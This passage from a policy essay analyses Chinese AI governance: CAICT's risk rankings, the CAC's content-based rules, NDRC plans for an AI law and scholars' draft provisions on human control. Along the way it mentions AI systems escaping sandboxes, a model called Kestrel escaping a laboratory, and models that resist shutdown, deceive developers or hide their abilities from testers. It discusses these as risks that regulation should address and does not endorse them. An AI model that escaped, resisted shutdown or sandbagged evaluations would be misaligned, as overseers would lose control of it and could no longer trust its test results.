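CAICT focused its own testing on a more immediate danger than loss of control. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk.

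ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which translates the report, concludes that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow global AI developments closely, so the low ranking was probably not due to ignorance.

The explanation based on perceived likelihood fits the order of events better than those based on growth or flexibility. In March 2026 several agencies warned about the OpenClaw agent, a danger people had seen for themselves, and by the end of June the state had ordered a mandatory standard on agents. The risk of AI escaping human control altogether is still covered only in guidance.

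However, CAICT advises the industry ministry and does not write the CAC's rules, so its report shows how some official experts think, not why the CAC acted as it did. The ranking is also dated, since it came before the sandbox escapes of 2026 and before a CAC official said in September that an extreme risk of loss of control was emerging. By CAICT's own method, resistance to shutdown should rank higher once it appears in current systems.

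A country that waits until a danger is likely may not have time to pass a law against it. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), similarly rejects the idea that China can "develop first, regulate later" with AI, because the risks could affect whole systems, according to Concordia AI's summary of Zhou's essay.

### The limits of a content regulator

The CAC built its AI rules on tests it already had for online speech, and those tests do not measure what a system can do. CAICT's report notes that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. A regulator that already has tests for content but none for loss of control will find it easier to write rules about content.

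The mandate slowed the CAC but did not stop it, since the CAC now manages the project for the mandatory standard on agents. That standard will apply only to agents offered to the public, so it stays close to what the CAC usually regulates.

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning, has made the main announcements about an AI law. If these bodies help to write the law, it may focus less on online content than the CAC's rules do. It may also focus less on loss of control, because the security ministry is concerned mainly with spying and the NDRC with economic growth.

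### Xi's call and the quarrel with Washington

In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI. The official summary repeated the established phrase that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* found the summary rather generic because it mentioned neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence.

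Xi Jinping's call for human control in July 2026 was more direct. He made it at China's biggest AI gathering, which he was attending for the first time, Concordia AI reports. He also spoke of managing AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The Framework that TC260 published two months later sorted risks in much the same terms, so the drafters and the leadership at least shared a vocabulary.

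A leader's statement matters in China because ministries base their plans on it. But Xi did not say who must keep AI under control or how, and officials could cite the same statement to support rules on shutdown or weapons, or tighter censorship.

In September 2026 the foreign ministry seemed to take a different position. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, had proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require China's cooperation. On 14 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) quotes the rebuke and notes that Amodei's essay also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

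TC260 released Framework 3.0, which warns about loss of control, on the same day. The two events can be reconciled, because Guo objected to an American company's plan for the pace of AI but did not deny that people could lose control of it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, takes a similar view in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Su says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

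Xi repeated his call during a state visit to Washington later that month. According to SCSP, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. After the visit, President Trump said he still intended to outpace China.

The rivalry with the United States gives Chinese officials a reason to avoid rules that could hold back their own laboratories. It also draws part of their attention abroad, because they see closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a threat to national security, ChinaTechNews reports. But the rivalry can be a reason to legislate too. Zhou argues that China needs AI regulation to influence global rules. Many duties to keep AI under control would hardly slow laboratories down, because a laboratory that has to tell the authorities when a model escapes, for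 example, can still train its next model at full speed.

Of these explanations, perceived likelihood and the content mandate best explain why regulators treat content and loss of control differently. Growth and rivalry would make officials cautious about any costly rule, and the wish for flexibility affects a rule's form more than its subject.

### Is guidance without penalties worth anything?

There is some evidence for taking Chinese guidance seriously. Earlier technical documents, such as TC260's requirements for chatbots, have become conditions of launch, and companies that follow TC260's work can prepare for a rule before it exists. Some companies are also taking loss of control more seriously. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness to ensure that models behave in line with human intentions and safety limits. It set out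 to recruit ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

ByteDance made this announcement a month after Framework 3.0 came out. The company attributed it to its models' growing capability, and people in China and the United States were already scrutinising the safety of agents. The Framework may have encouraged the decision, but the timing alone is not enough evidence that it did.

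The record of the companies' own promises is less encouraging. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the industry alliance AIIA. They promised, among other things, to test their models for safety and be more open about how they manage risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treated corporate commitments as one of the main developments of that winter.

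The commitments have remained voluntary. A company that breaks one may lose some reputation, but it does not lose its filing. The commitments also did not lead quickly to new safety departments. Seed will be the first frontier laboratory in China with a department dedicated to safety and alignment, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). If so, none of the other frontier laboratories had created one in the 22 months after the signing, although some may have had smaller teams doing similar work. In November 2026, the industry produced another voluntary text, the self-discipline pact on agents, rather than turning the earlier promises into duties.

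Sceptics therefore argue that guidance lets the government tell foreign audiences that it takes loss of control seriously without fining developers that ignore the risk. They can also point out that China has no equivalent of California's SB 53. That law, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

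SB 53 passes all three parts of the test used here, because it places an enforceable duty on named kinds of company and part of that duty concerns control. But it is mainly a transparency law. Companies write their own safety plans, and the law doesn't require a working off switch. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* calls California a leader in an American regulatory "mess" but notes that people can quibble about how effective its law is.

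China could adopt a similar reporting duty without slowing its developers much, which weakens the claim that Beijing must choose between growth and control. It also weakens the defence that guidance is simply an early stage of regulation, because someone can notice that a model has escaped and tell the authorities without a mature test for deception or resistance.

The supporters of guidance are right about the mildest grade of loss of control, where advice on agents' permissions is becoming a mandatory standard. For models that resist or deceive their developers, the sceptics have the stronger argument so far. TC260 described these dangers to developers in September 2026, but no authority has announced a binding rule requiring developers to look for them.

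### In and out of the legislative plans

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, China's State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). The plan has since changed several times.

| Date | Who | Position on an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council | Its annual plans listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature |
| May 2025 | State Council | Its plan mentioned only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI |
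| April 2026 | Two articles in state media | The time for a unified law had not come |
| July 2026 | NDRC | It would speed up the AI law |
| November 2026 | NDRC | It would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

Throughout 2024 and 2025, the legislature's plans referred to "legislative projects" without naming a law. Concordia AI concluded in 2025 that an AI law was still on the agenda but no longer urgent. Zhang Linghan disagreed that it had stalled, arguing that legislative plans are not rigid and that the new wording reflected a broader strategy of updating many laws together.

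Supporters of a single AI law continued to argue, in a proposal quoted by Geopolitechs, that existing national laws on data and personal information each cover only one element of AI, and that local regulations such as Shanghai's rank too low to handle a technology that crosses provincial borders. They did not mention loss of control in either argument, but both would apply to it. For example, an escaped model could easily be in one province and its victim in another.

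The official mood shifted toward faster legislation in the summer of 2026. In early July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that the AI law would move faster, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* ("NDRC to speed up the AI Law", 2026).

### What the NDRC announced in November

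On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, explained how China would balance AI safety and development under its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Zhou Yifei (周逸斐, 2026) reported the explanation in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* ("How should China respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs?").

Wang said the government would draw on China's experience of governing AI and speed up foundational, comprehensive legislation as the main structure of a system of AI laws. It would also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards and ethical guidelines would cover an AI system's whole life, and officials would periodically review the rules and change those that no longer fitted.

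The standards matter most for loss of control. If they cover the whole life of a system, they will apply to research and development, which the filing rules cover only when a company plans a public launch. A standard for the development stage could include a test of whether a model obeys a stop command before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. But Wang did not say whether the standards would be mandatory.

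Wang also said that the government would encourage developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If this became a legal duty, it would fill part of the gap that Kestrel's escape exposed, since the current deadlines depend on how much damage an incident causes. But the Chinese verb Wang used, *tuidong* (推动, "push for" or "promote"), does not commit the government to imposing such a duty.

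Much of the rest was meant to reassure companies. They would get transition periods, compliance advice and "regulatory sandboxes" for trying new products, with more room for mistakes. Wang named job losses, discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private information and emotional dependence as social concerns, but loss of control does not appear in the published answer.

At the same press conference, Wang did mention several AI safety incidents around the world that year. Sina Finance (2026) reported in *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* ("NDRC: countries must face AI safety challenges together") that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security emergency. Wang concluded that no single company or country could solve the problem, and called for shared safety standards and cooperation on risk warnings and emergency response. Wang thus used the incidents to argue for international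 cooperation, not for a duty on Chinese developers.

Wang's answer left most of the important choices open:

- which body will write the law, and when the legislature will receive it;
- whether it will be a single detailed statute or a short one that other rules fill in;
- whether it will cover models that a laboratory uses only in-house;
- whether any official will have the power to stop the development of a model.

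### What the scholars' drafts say about control

Several groups of scholars have written draft laws while they wait. Zhou Hui at CASS and Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law led the first two groups. Nanjing University published a third draft in April 2026. Concordia AI covered expert drafts again in its 15 October newsletter, and Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of its draft on 7 November.

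The drafts show which ideas are circulating, but they are not official texts. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy.

| Proposal | Human control | Stopping a system | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars' draft (Zhang's group) | Developers and providers set up human supervision and audits | Not part of the article on human intervention | The principle applies to AI developers in general |
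| Zhou Hui's essay | The law covers a system from design to retirement | The State Council can suspend development or deployment | The power is aimed at possible superintelligent systems |
| Nanjing draft 1.0 | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users | No specific duty in aisafetychina's summary | Some capabilities can make an activity high-risk |
| Zhejiang draft 2.0 | An agent may not widen its own authority | The user can suspend or revoke its mandate | The reported rules concern agents acting for somebody |

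Article 9 of the scholars' draft, on human intervention, comes closest to a general duty of control. In CSET's translation, it requires developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their AI, and to set up human supervision and audits "in accordance with law". Article 7 adds a duty to take the technical and management measures needed for safety and reliability, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. Both articles address developers directly, but they are principles, and a company could satisfy Article 9 with a supervisor who can watch a model but not stop it.

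Zhou Hui proposes a much stronger measure, a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. The power would apply before launch, so an in-house laboratory could not avoid it. It would suit the most serious case better than any existing Chinese rule on AI, provided officials used it while they could still stop the system. Zhou presents it as a step to take after a comprehensive law has passed, and wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse.

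Those conditions would be hard to write. If officials had to prove that a model could threaten human survival, they might get the power too late. But they could use it against a company they disliked if a vague suspicion were enough. Thresholds based on measured abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to other machines, would be more objective, though a model that hides its abilities from testers could score below the thresholds.

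The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the two earlier drafts, because it is meant to be a "basic law" that leaves the details to other rules. It bans some uses of AI outright, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and places others in a high-risk category. That category includes activities that could cause systemic risk and involve AI with capabilities such as automated decision-making or social mobilisation. A general-purpose model might qualify even if its developer had no particular use in mind. "Social mobilisation" also appears in the CAC's test for public services, so this draft retains the older concern with content.

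Zhejiang's draft deals with agents in the most practical detail. Cowhig (2026) translated a report on it by the Chinese outlet Cover News. Anyone who provides or deploys an agent to act for a user would have to let the user define its task, its powers and how long they last. The agent could have no more authority than the task requires, and it could not gain more by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. Li Wenlong, who wrote the draft, says that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants, for example, would not be allowed to order or pay for a meal.

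The user could also suspend or revoke the agent's mandate. This legal power matters for deciding who pays for an unwanted meal, but it would stop the agent only if the provider also had to build a control that works when the user withdraws permission. The draft is therefore better suited to an agent that exceeds its permissions than to one that resists correction.

### What a law could change

Most simply, an AI law would give departmental rules on control a firmer legal basis than the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law does. Even a short law like Nanjing's could help if it made developers responsible for keeping their systems under human control. The CAC or the science ministry could then write the tests and penalties and revise them without going back to the legislature. This would also answer much of the objection that a law is too rigid for AI.

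In Suzhou, where Kestrel escaped, the scholars' draft would have required the laboratory to assess the model's risks and supervise it, which would have given the freight company's lawyers a statutory duty to cite. Zhou's safety valve would have allowed the State Council to suspend further work on Kestrel, although it would be very unlikely to do so over an incident that idled lorries for two days. Zhejiang's rules on mandates would have added little, because Kestrel was not acting for a customer.

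An AI law could also change little. If it consisted mainly of support for industry and general principles, it would repeat the AI clause at greater length. The NDRC's emphasis on lower compliance costs makes that a real possibility. Whether the law includes an incident-reporting duty would be a modest test of the government's intentions, because Wang has already said that companies should report incidents and reporting them would cost little.
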